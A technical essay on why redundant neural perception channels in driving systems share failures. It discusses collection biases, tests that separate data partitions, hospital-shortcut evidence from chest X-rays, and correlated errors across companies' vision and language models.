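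This near-equality implies that the networks share many of their failures. Suppose each network is wrong on 10% of images. They would disagree on 20% if they never failed on the same image, because every failure would produce a disagreement, and on none if they always made identical mistakes. A disagreement rate of 10% is halfway between these extremes, so at least half of each network's failures fall on images that the other also gets wrong. With more than two classes the share can be higher, because two wrong networks may still give different answers.

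Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They compared pairs trained on separate halves of the data with pairs that shared the data and differed only in their starting weights or the order of the training images.

| Training data | Test error divided by disagreement | Share of failures that must coincide (calculated) |
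|---|---|---|
| Separate halves | 0.9 to 1.0 | At least 44% to 50% |
| Same data | 1.0 to 1.3 | At least 50% to 62% |

Jiang and colleagues had expected networks trained on the same data to agree far more than they did. Training on separate data made surprisingly little difference. Even then, at least close to half of each network's failures must have coincided with failures of the other. The last column gives minimum values, so the exact effect of the split cannot be determined from it. Still, these values are hard to reconcile with independent failures, which, if rare, would make the disagreement rate almost twice the error rate.

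The pattern also held when they trained networks on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, where error rates reached 50% to 60%.

Jiang and colleagues explain the near-equality through *calibration*. A group of networks is calibrated if the share of networks that choose a class matches the chance that the class is correct. For example, if 80% of the networks report a pedestrian in each image of a set, and 80% of those images contain one, a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.32. Jiang and colleagues prove that this equality holds on average for calibrated networks. They do not prove that training produces calibrated networks, although the networks in their experiments were close to calibrated.

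Shared blind spots break calibration. If every network trained on a company's data ignores people on mobility scooters, any two of them agree on every scooter image and are both wrong, so on those images disagreement is 0 and the error rate is 100%. Unfamiliar images can also break calibration. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches and tested them on the other kinds. Disagreement stayed close to the error rate in many of these tests. For pretrained networks, it did not when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

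A fleet operator can still use disagreement to notice problems on the road. If two channels that normally disagree on 2% of images start to disagree on 6%, at least one of them is performing poorly. But low disagreement is not evidence of safety. When a detector only reports whether a pedestrian is present, two channels that fail on the same image give the same wrong answer, so a team that labels only the images on which its channels disagree will never find these shared failures.

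### Three or more channels

Pairwise figures do not determine how well a majority vote works. With three channels, the vote fails whenever at least two of them do:

P(vote fails) = P(A and B fail) + P(A and C fail) + P(B and C fail) − 2 × P(all three fail)

Suppose three channels decide by majority vote, and each pair of channels fails together on 1% of images. The vote is wrong on 1% of images if every pair fails on the same ones, and on 3% if each pair fails on different ones. The pairwise coincident failure rate is the same in both cases, so a team that uses a majority vote should count failures across the whole group.

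A vote can also be worse than the best channel alone. In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida trained a neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest on the same handwritten digits. The best of the three misclassified 1.09% of the test images, and all three misclassified 0.66%. Networks with different architectures did better, all failing together on 0.29%. Even so, a majority vote of three models did not always beat the best model.

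Two weaker models, B and C, can outvote the best model, A. The vote corrects A on images where A is wrong and both B and C are right, but it overrules A on images where A is right and B and C make the same mistake. If B and C make different mistakes, there may be no majority. The vote improves on A only if it corrects more wrong answers than it loses right ones. Splitting the data equally among three channels makes it less likely that one will be much more accurate than the others, but each channel will have less data than a single network trained on everything.

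### Counting failures in object detectors

A driving image often contains many objects, so a team has to decide whether to count failures by image or by object. Nagao and Machida did both with their five detectors. At least one detector made no mistakes in 77.1% of images, and at least one was right on 95.6% of objects. The coincident failure rate for the same outputs is therefore 22.9% by image and 4.4% by object, and neither figure means much unless the team says which it counted.

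Nagao and Machida prefer to count by object, because counting by image makes a whole image a failure if every detector misses one distant car. The drawback for safety is that their measure includes falsely reported objects. If only one detector reports an object that isn't there, this counts as an error that the others covered. Suppose an image contains ten pedestrians, and both detectors miss the same two. The measure is 80%. If one detector now also reports ten pedestrians who do not exist, the measure rises to 90%, even though both detectors still miss the same two people and the car may brake for ten imaginary ones. A safety team should therefore count missed objects and false reports separately.

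This may affect how the detectors rank. Among the 21 pairs that Nagao and Machida tested, FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage, with at least one of them right on 92.9% of objects. The lowest was 84.2%, for SSD and YOLOv5n. Pairs of YOLO models, which have similar designs, also had low coverage. These results suggest that large differences in architecture can reduce shared errors, unlike the extra layer that Gottschalk and colleagues tried.

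But SSD was also the least accurate of the five detectors tested individually. FCOS and SSD were the pair that could in principle cover the most errors, but when the system accepted every object that either one reported, its mean average precision was 0.551, compared with 0.570 for FCOS alone. The pair did worse because the system had no way to determine which detector was correct.

### Evidence from large language models

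Nogueira and colleagues measured dependence among much larger models, but on a different task. They had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests and combined them in groups of three or five by majority vote.

| Programs in the group | Reliability, group of 3 | Share of ideal gain | Reliability, group of 5 | Share of ideal gain |
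|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.90 | 43% | 0.91 | 44% |
| All from one model | 0.92 | 27% | 0.94 | 24% |
| From at least two models | 0.90 | 44% | 0.91 | 44% |

Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88, so voting added little. Mixing models brought the groups closer to independence, while changing the prompt had little effect. But the groups from a single model were the most reliable, possibly because the stronger models wrote more of the programs that passed the basic tests and so accounted for more of these groups. As with the networks trained on separate halves, the arrangement with the better relative score did not have fewer failures.

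Nogueira and colleagues also measured how many standard deviations each pair's shared failures were above the number expected by chance. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, and they concluded that failures are more strongly correlated on difficult inputs. But this score equals ρ√(T − 1), where T is the number of tests, so it increases with T even if ρ stays the same. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases. If all ten ordinary tests counted, the two scores correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, and most of the difference between the scores comes from the larger number of edge cases.

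Manual inspection showed that programs that failed on different tests often contained the same underlying fault. Two neural channels could likewise share a weakness that makes them fail on different images in one test set and on the same images in another.

This study did not separate the models' training data, and the comparison of object detectors did not vary it either. The direct measurements of how splitting the data affects dependence come from much smaller networks, so a developer can't use them to work out how far ρ would fall for two large detectors, particularly if both start from pretrained weights.

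### Breaking the failures down by condition

Once a team knows how often its channels fail together, it can test possible causes by grouping the images. Bommasani and colleagues have a version of their ratio for groups of people, and the same calculation works for driving conditions. The team multiplies the two channels' failure rates within each condition, then averages the products, weighting each by how common the condition is. The result is how often both channels would fail together if the condition were the only link between their failures.

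Return to the two detectors that each failed on 3% of images. Suppose 20% of the images show night scenes, and each channel fails on 11% of these but only 1% of the daytime images. If darkness were the only link, the coincident failure rate would be

0.2 × 0.11² + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.25%

That is 25 images out of 10,000, compared with 9 under full independence and the 180 that the team counted. Darkness therefore accounts for only 16 of the 171 extra coincident failures. The team could also group the images by distance, weather, clothing or a combination of these.

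The groups must not become too small. If every image formed its own group, the calculation would reproduce the observed 180 exactly and seem to explain everything. The team can guard against this by choosing the groups on one part of the test set and checking them on another. The team can also group images only by recorded conditions. If pedestrians in the dataset nearly always appear near crossings, and both channels have learned to rely on the crossing, the resulting failures will remain unexplained until someone labels where each pedestrian is standing.

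## Finding the collection biases that every partition shares

Pedestrians in a driving dataset may nearly always appear near crossings because the fleet recorded mostly in town centres. This is a *collection bias*, a regularity that comes from how a team gathered its data and not from the task. A random split copies it into every partition, so both channels can learn it and then miss the same person on a country road.

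### How a random split copies a bias

Suppose 10,000 of a developer's 100,000 images show rain. If the developer shuffles the images and gives half to each channel, each partition gets about 5,000 rainy images, and in 95% of shuffles the number is within 93 of that. Each partition also keeps roughly the same links between features. If 95% of the pedestrians in the dataset are near a crossing, about 95% of those in each partition are too.

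Every stage of the collection can leave such a regularity:

| Stage | Regularity in both partitions | What both channels may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera mount | Every camera sits at the height of a car's windscreen | Pedestrians seen from the cab of a lorry |
| Image processing | The camera software sharpens every frame in the same way | Faint outlines after a software update |
| Routes | Pedestrians are near crossings | People on the hard shoulder of a motorway |
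| Hours | Test drivers work from nine to five | Pedestrians at night |
| Weather | The fleet recorded during one summer | People in heavy winter clothes, against snow |
| Selection of clips | The cars keep only clips in which an earlier detector reported a pedestrian | Pedestrians whom the earlier detector missed |

Selection rules are easy to overlook. A fleet records more video than it can store, so its cars discard most of the footage. If an earlier detector decides which clips to keep, the people it misses never reach either partition, and both new networks can end up missing the same kinds of people.

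Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, add two other biases. Labellers may give the same type of object different names, and the *negative set*, the images that do not show the object, may be unrepresentative. When they tested car and person detectors against backgrounds from six datasets instead of one, performance dropped by about 20% for three of the datasets. If most of a fleet's images without pedestrians come from motorways, both channels may treat a pavement as a sign of a person and brake even when the pavement is empty.

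Splitting a dataset by group does not help with a bias that every group shares. *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (2024) describes Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, as Eurocentric. Both channels would learn a European view of traffic no matter how a developer divided that dataset.

Sometimes the data contain groups with different biases, and a random split puts those biases in every partition. *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (2020) gives the example of two groups of annotators who write questions about sport, one choosing mostly pictures of tennis and the other mostly football. Splitting the data by annotator group would keep the two biases in separate partitions.

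### Rare conditions and absent conditions

Suppose a condition such as an overturned lorry occurs on average once per million frames, and a dataset of a million independent frames is split into two partitions of 500,000. The probability that a given partition lacks the condition is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^500,000, or about 0.61. The probability that both lack it is 0.61², or about 0.37. If the fleet never meets the condition, both partitions are certain to lack it.

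| Frames in the whole dataset | Both partitions lack the rare condition | Both lack the absent condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 100% |
| 3 million | 5% | 100% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 100% |

Collecting more of the same data therefore helps with rare conditions but not with absent ones. For video, the table understates the risk that both halves lack a rare condition. If the lorry always appears in clips of 100 frames, an average of one frame per million means one clip per 100 million frames. A million-frame dataset then has a 99% chance of lacking it in both halves.

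A developer cannot tell from the data alone whether an unseen condition is rare or absent. If a million independent frames contain no example, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the condition occurs less than about three times per million frames in that fleet's driving. The collection plan is more informative, since it may show, for example, that the fleet recorded only in summer.

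Whether a condition is rare in the data or absent from it also affects how much harm the gap can do. A rare condition is usually rare on the road too, provided the fleet drives as the customers will. But an absent one may be common in use, as snow is for Norwegian customers every winter.

### Comparing the data with the conditions of use

The first check is to compare each partition's recorded attributes with the conditions in which the car will drive. Suppose a developer has these figures:

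| Condition | Partition A | Partition B | Expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 8% | 8% | 30% |
| Rain | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Rain at night | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Snow | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Comparing A with B reveals no problem, because the split gave them similar data. The gaps appear only when both are compared with the last column, whose figures have to come from outside the dataset, such as from weather records and customers' journeys. Rain alone looks adequately covered, but there is too little rain in darkness, so the developer should compare combinations of attributes as well as single ones.

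Datasets often don't record the attribute needed to check for a bias. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares four public collections of chest X-rays and finds that one of them, MIMIC-CXR, has no data on age or sex. Another, PadChest, does record age, and patients under 40 make up only 6.3% of its cases. For driving data, *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes annotating the missing attributes, and does this for people and vehicles in six datasets from Europe, the US and China.

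Annotators can add only attributes that someone thinks of, and few people would think of an image file's compression setting. A classifier can look for differences that nobody has listed.

### Training a classifier to tell partitions apart

The second check is to train a network to predict which partition an image belongs to, then test it on new images. Torralba and Efros introduced this test for whole datasets and called it "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 object-recognition datasets. It identified the source of 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. When they used only images cropped to a single car, from five datasets, accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

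Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test on much larger and more varied collections. YFCC contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp contain captioned images from across the web. After training on a million images from each, a network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

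The result also holds beyond web photographs. *A First Look at Dataset Bias in License Plate Recognition* (2022) reports that a small network identified the source of licence-plate images from Brazil and mainland China with more than 95% accuracy.

Liu and He also ran a control that corresponds exactly to a random split. They drew three non-overlapping sets of images from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell the sets apart. With 10,000 images in each set and no *augmentation* (random alterations of the training images), the network memorised which set every training image came from. On new images, it was right about 33% of the time, no better than guessing. With 100,000 images in each set, it could not even memorise the training images.

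If a developer divides one dataset at random between two channels, a network trained to tell the partitions apart should therefore be right about 50% of the time. With 10,000 independent test images, any accuracy from 49% to 51% is consistent with guessing. Such a result would show that the network can't distinguish the partitions, but both could still contain the same biases, including ones the network could detect.

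After a group split, the developer should test the classifier on whole drives held out from its training. Otherwise it may recognise a particular bridge from A's partition and score highly, even though the two partitions have the same cameras, hours and weather.

### What the classifier recognises

When a classifier can accurately tell two sources apart, its accuracy shows that they differ, but not how. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) investigated this in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* by reducing the images from YFCC, CC and DataComp to one kind of information at a time and training a new classifier on each version.

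| Information that remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth at each pixel | 73.1% |
| A map of the types of object | 69.8% |
| A caption written by another model | 63.8% to 66.1% |
| Boxes with the names of objects | 61.9% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |
| None (guessing) | 33.3% |

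They concluded that the datasets differ substantially in content. YFCC has more outdoor scenes with people, for example, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) argues instead that the classifiers mostly detect traces of resizing. The datasets contain images of different sizes, and resizing an image to a standard 224 by 224 pixels leaves a faint pattern that depends on its original size. Liu and He had tried to rule out such traces by adding noise or blur, and accuracy stayed at 75% or more. Saleknia and Sabokrou object that noise and blur do not remove the resizing pattern.

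To test their explanation, they gave trained classifiers artificial textures with no content. Three networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-by-100-pixel textures to DataComp, where that size is common. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72% when all images were reduced to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged to the standard size. They also sorted the images into three clusters by content, using DINOv2 features and no dataset labels. The clusters matched the datasets for only 47% of images.

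These experiments make a good case that resizing contributes a lot, but I doubt it explains everything. An accuracy of about 70% is still twice that of guessing, although some resizing traces may have survived the extra step. A classifier could also identify the dataset from captions, which contain no pixels. The clustering result is weaker evidence than it looks, because clustering groups images by their largest differences, such as whether they show indoor or outdoor scenes, and can miss smaller differences between datasets.

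For redundant channels, why a classifier can tell two datasets apart matters more than how accurately it does so. If two fleets drove the same streets but saved their images at different sizes, a classifier might tell their datasets apart almost perfectly, even though the pedestrians in both were always near crossings. A drop in task performance when a network is tested on the other dataset is better evidence of a relevant difference. When Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others, average precision fell from 53.4% to 27.5%. Finding out whether such differences also reduce coincident failures requires testing the channels together.

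### When an invisible trace becomes a shortcut

A trace of processing can still affect the task if it is linked to the correct answer. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) showed that the features of widely used image networks reflect JPEG compression and camera model as well as content. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) then looked for the cause.

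Researchers recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 different JPEG settings. They assigned each object class a setting and varied the share of images that received their class's setting instead of a random one. When all the settings were random, the trained network's features revealed almost nothing about the compression. As more images received their class's setting, the features revealed more about the compression. The network also became better at recognising objects in test images with the same link between class and setting, but worse on the original test images.

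Similar links arise without any manipulation. In a large web collection, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A driving fleet could create such a link by fitting its newest cameras to the cars that work in city centres. The new cameras' noise pattern would then predict pedestrians, and a random split would leave this correlation in both channels' training data. Channels that share pretrained weights can also inherit a sensitivity to such camera differences from those weights.

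### Removing or swapping the suspected cue

The third check is to change only the suspected cue and see whether the outputs change. To test for reliance on crossings, a team can paint out the crossing in pictures of pedestrians, and add a crossing to pictures of empty roads to look for false alarms.

With redundant channels, the team should run both on the same altered images and count the errors they share. Suppose both channels detect the pedestrian in each of 1,000 pictures. After the team paints out the crossings, A misses 120 pedestrians and B misses 110, including 80 that both miss. If the failures were independent, both would miss about 13 of the same pedestrians. Painting can leave marks that also cause misses, so the team should separately paint over a patch of road of the same size elsewhere in each original picture. If the channels then share only five misses, most of the 80 came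 from removing the crossings.

Medical researchers use several versions of this test. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a model that modifies chest X-rays to expose and correct shortcuts. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) compares existing images instead. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network may learn to look for the drain. The paper tests how well networks recognise a collapsed lung when a drain is present and when it is absent. The available annotations covered drains only in patients with the condition, so the researchers trained another network to find drains in everyone else.

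These tests require a suspected bias. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) describes a way to find one by training twin networks on different parts of a dataset and using the mistakes each makes on images it did not train on to expose a spurious correlation. A developer with two channels can try something similar by running A on B's training images and reviewing A's most confident mistakes. If most of those images show people far from a crossing, the crossing is worth testing.

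Once a team has found a shortcut, it can weaken the cue in the training data. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to grey greatly reduced a network's sensitivity to traces left by image processing and by the camera. These changes would not remove a crossing that the network uses as a cue for pedestrians. For that, the team needs pictures of pedestrians away from crossings.

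### Networks that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documented a collection bias in 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Mount Sinai's patients were often too ill to leave the ward, and its labels also counted cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

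A network could identify the hospital in more than 99.9% of the test images from Mount Sinai and NIH. It could score fairly well from the hospital alone, because about 91% of the pneumonia images in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ignored the image and rated every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to be ill than every NIH patient had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.861. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5.

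Zech and colleagues then trained networks to detect pneumonia, keeping each patient's images on one side of the split between training and test data.

| Training data | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at NIH | AUC on both combined | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained only there. Most of its apparent advantage therefore came from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's. It had also learned something about lungs, since it had the highest score at Indiana, although that estimate is imprecise because the test set had only 39 pneumonia cases.

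A direct test of the shortcut used five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how much the pneumonia rate varied between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both combined | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
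| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the networks did better on new patients from the same two hospitals but tended to do worse at Indiana.

### What two channels would share

Zech and colleagues did not train redundant channels, but their results suggest that two channels could share a bias even if they were trained on different patients. If a developer combined the two hospitals' data and divided the patients at random, pneumonia would appear in about 34% of the Mount Sinai images and 1% of the NIH images in each partition. Both channels could learn to recognise the hospital, and would then tend to miss pneumonia in NIH patients and report it in healthy Mount Sinai patients.

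Suppose each channel misses 5% of the pneumonia cases from Mount Sinai and 60% of those from NIH. If 91% of the cases come from Mount Sinai, each channel misses about 10% overall. Even if the hospital were the only link between their failures, both would miss 0.91 × 0.05² + 0.09 × 0.6², or about 3.5% of cases, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Both channels could still have an excellent AUC on a shared test set from the same two hospitals, so the team would also need to test on images from a third hospital.

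Hiding the obvious markers would probably not conceal an image's source. Zech and colleagues' network had learned to detect the metal token that technicians at some hospitals place in the corner of the image. But in a sample of NIH images, almost three quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, converted X-rays from four datasets to the same file format and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the corners. A network still identified the source with about 99% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It reached 89% from the outlines of organs alone.

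Giving both hospitals the same share of pneumonia cases addresses the shortcut more directly. In the balanced training set, the hospital did not predict the diagnosis, and the network scored about the same at Indiana as on the combined test set. Balancing the data before splitting it protects both channels, but the developer has to discard many images.

Training each channel on a different hospital's images would also stop it from using the hospital to predict the diagnosis, because every image in a partition would come from the same hospital. Shortcuts within a hospital could remain. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers,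 and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

Data from one institution can also differ between periods. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays scored an AUC of 0.76 on images from the collection it had trained on, and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution that ran for almost a year longer. A random split of the first collection would have given neither channel any images from that extra year.

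## Drawing the data from different fleets, regions or organisations

A developer can train the second channel on data that someone else gathered. A *data source* is a separate act of collection, with its own fleet, region, organisation or sensor. If one fleet recorded in town centres in summer and another on country roads in winter, the two channels are less likely to learn the same false pattern about crossings or to both lack training data on snow. But each channel will then meet conditions on the road that only the other has trained on.

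### What a second source changes

Let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the difficulty of input x for networks trained on sources A and B. If the two samples are independent, Littlewood and Miller's formula applies:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov[θ_A(x), θ_B(x)]

With a single source, the covariance is the variance of θ(x), which no split of the data can remove. A second source reduces the covariance only by changing which inputs are hard. If every input is harder by the same amount c under source B than under source A, the covariance is unchanged and the probability of coincident failure rises by c times p_A.

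A developer can apply the same reasoning to one kind of input at a time. Pooling the data from all sources and splitting it at random gives both channels the same difficulty q. Separate sources reduce coincident failures on that kind of input only if θ_A × θ_B is less than q². For example, if q is 0.1 for snow, the pooled channels both fail on 1% of snowy images. If A has never trained on snow and fails on half of those images, B has to fail on less than 2% of them for the pair to do better. If B fails on 4%, it is much better in snow than either pooled channel, but the pair fails together twice as often as the pooled pair.

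### Error overlap between image classifiers

The most direct evidence comes from networks that classify photographs of everyday objects. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 networks with a standard one, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. These differed from it in starting weights, training settings, architecture, training objective or training data. The main comparison used only networks with an accuracy of 74% to 78%, so that differences in how much their errors overlapped would not simply reflect differences in accuracy.

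They counted the test images that exactly one network of a pair got right. Adding the two error rates counts every coincident failure twice and every other failure once, so subtracting this count, as a fraction of all test images, and halving the result gives the rate of coincident failures. The last two columns use this calculation.

| Network paired with ResNet-50 | Main difference | Exactly one right | Both wrong (calculated) | ρ (calculated) |
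|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Starting weights | 8.5% | 19.4% | 0.76 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 11.4% | 17.6% | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 14.7% | 17.1% | 0.60 |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 17.6% | 0.65 |
| ViT-S/16 | Larger version of ImageNet, and architecture | 12.5% | 16.6% | 0.65 |
| CLIP-S, final layer trained on ImageNet | Captioned web images, and objective | 16.9% | 15.5% | 0.54 |
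| ALIGN, no training on ImageNet | Captioned web images, and objective | 23% | 12.5% | 0.37 |

The calculated values are rough, because a separate count in the same paper gives fewer shared failures than the reported accuracies imply. Still, replacing the reseeded network with ALIGN clearly reduced coincident failures, by about a third, at almost the same accuracy. Gottschalk and colleagues saw no comparable reduction from training on separate halves of one dataset, and concluded that a correlation below 0.5 is hard to reach for networks that use the same sensor.

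It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the data. CLIP and ALIGN were trained to match pictures with captions, while ResNet-50 was trained to assign classes, so the training objective differed as well as the data source. SimCLR was trained with a different objective on the same ImageNet pictures, and its overlap with ResNet-50 was no lower than that of some networks that differed only in architecture. ViT-S/16 had a similar result with the same objective and different data, but that data included ImageNet, so it was hardly a separate source. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the pairs with the least overlap tended to differ in both objective and data.

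CLIP-S was better on human-made objects, and ResNet-50 was better on animals and plants. CLIP-S and SimCLR showed a similar split, although their training objectives are of the same type. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that CLIP's separately collected images caused it, though the two networks also differ in architecture. Using a different data source in this way lowers the covariance, because each source makes different inputs hard.

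A driving team that trains the same detector in the same way on another fleet's recordings has changed only the data, so it should expect a smaller reduction than ALIGN's.

Different training also made it easier to tell which network to trust. The more the networks differed, the more confident each tended to be on the images that it alone got right. ResNet-50 and ALIGN were each right on about 76% of images, and at least one of them was right on about 87.5%. Averaging their outputs, after correcting for the different scales of their confidences, gave an accuracy of 83.4%.

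### Separate companies whose systems fail together

A developer may prefer to buy the second channel from another company, which will have collected its own data. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined how often buying from another company produces different failures. They used an audit that covered eleven datasets and three competing commercial services for each task. Google, Microsoft and Face++ supplied the systems that recognise emotions in pictures of faces, and Google, Microsoft and IBM supplied those that recognise spoken commands.

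| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | Expected if independent (calculated) | Share of the best service's failures that both others repeat (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (faces) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 54% |
| AFNET (faces) | 28%, 32%, 36% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 64% |
| EXPW (faces) | 27%, 35%, 38% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 67% |
| FER+ (faces) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 42% |
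| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 53% |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.001% | 13% |

In most rows, about half of the best service's failures remain with two other companies' systems as backups. The two speech datasets matter most for safety because their error rates are low. The three services failed together about 260 times as often on FLUENT, and about 200 times as often on AMNIST, as they would if their failures were independent.

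Some of these shared failures may be errors in the test labels, since people often disagree about the emotion in a face. Ten people labelled each FER+ picture, and the services failed together more often on pictures the labellers disagreed on. But all three also failed on some pictures that nearly everyone labelled the same way.

A second check used 656 photographs of skin lesions, two diagnostic networks from separate research groups and two dermatologists. When both dermatologists classified a lesion correctly, the networks failed together about as often as independent networks would, but their failures were still dependent when both dermatologists were wrong. Some inputs therefore seem to be hard wherever the training data comes from.

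The result also depended on skin tone. On the darkest skin, both networks failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On the lightest skin, they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no such difference. A shortage of dark skin in both groups' training images would produce this pattern, and could arise even if the groups shared no images, but Toups and colleagues did not test that explanation.

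Updates did little to remove the shared failures. Toups and colleagues looked at every case in which one service's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point within a year. On average, both competitors also made 27% of the mistakes the service could have corrected, but these shared mistakes accounted for only 10% of its corrections. On one dataset, Amazon's service for judging whether a review is positive corrected 78 shared mistakes and introduced 78 new ones. A second supplier that steadily improves its channel may therefore make the pair only slightly safer.

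Toups and colleagues could not say how much training data the services shared, because the companies do not publish it. Many commercial systems start from the same few large pretrained models, and Toups and colleagues expect this to be part of the explanation.

### How far the language-model results apply

Researchers have compared many more systems from separate companies in language than in vision. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Across 71 models on another, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Most of this agreement was also present between models from different companies, since belonging to the same company raised it by only 7 percentage points on the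 first leaderboard and 2 on the second, after accounting for accuracy and other recorded characteristics.

A buyer should ask about the origins of models even when they come from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both failed, although neither company had publicly described a connection.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Their measure of similarity extends *error consistency* to include which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was. Error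 consistency is the agreement between two systems beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance, divided by the largest such excess possible. For two equally accurate channels, it equals ρ.

These results bear on perception only indirectly. The leaderboard study measured how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but a car with two detectors depends on how often both are wrong, which the study did not measure. Detectors can miss a pedestrian in only one way, so two that both do so would score 100% on the leaderboard measure. Language model developers also draw heavily on the same public web, while each car fleet records the streets it drives on. However, many vision networks start from weights trained on public images, so the comparison does hold for shared public data.

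### What separate sources can still share

Data from two fleets with different owners, cars and countries may still introduce the same fault into both channels. A developer should check at least the following before treating the fleets as separate.

| What the sources share | How both channels can fail | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Both inherit the same blind spot | The origin of every weight file |
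| A network that labels images automatically | Both learn its mistakes | The name and version of the labelling network |
| A labelling contractor or rulebook | Both treat people on scooters as background | The written rules and the contractor's name |
| Public data added to private recordings | Both train on the same images | A list of added datasets, and a search for near-duplicates across the sources |
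| Camera supplier | Both learn to rely on the same processing trace | Camera models and software versions |
| Recording habits | Both lack night, snow or motorways | The hours, routes and weather of each fleet |
| The physical conditions of driving | Both miss distant or hidden pedestrians | Joint failures on a common test set |

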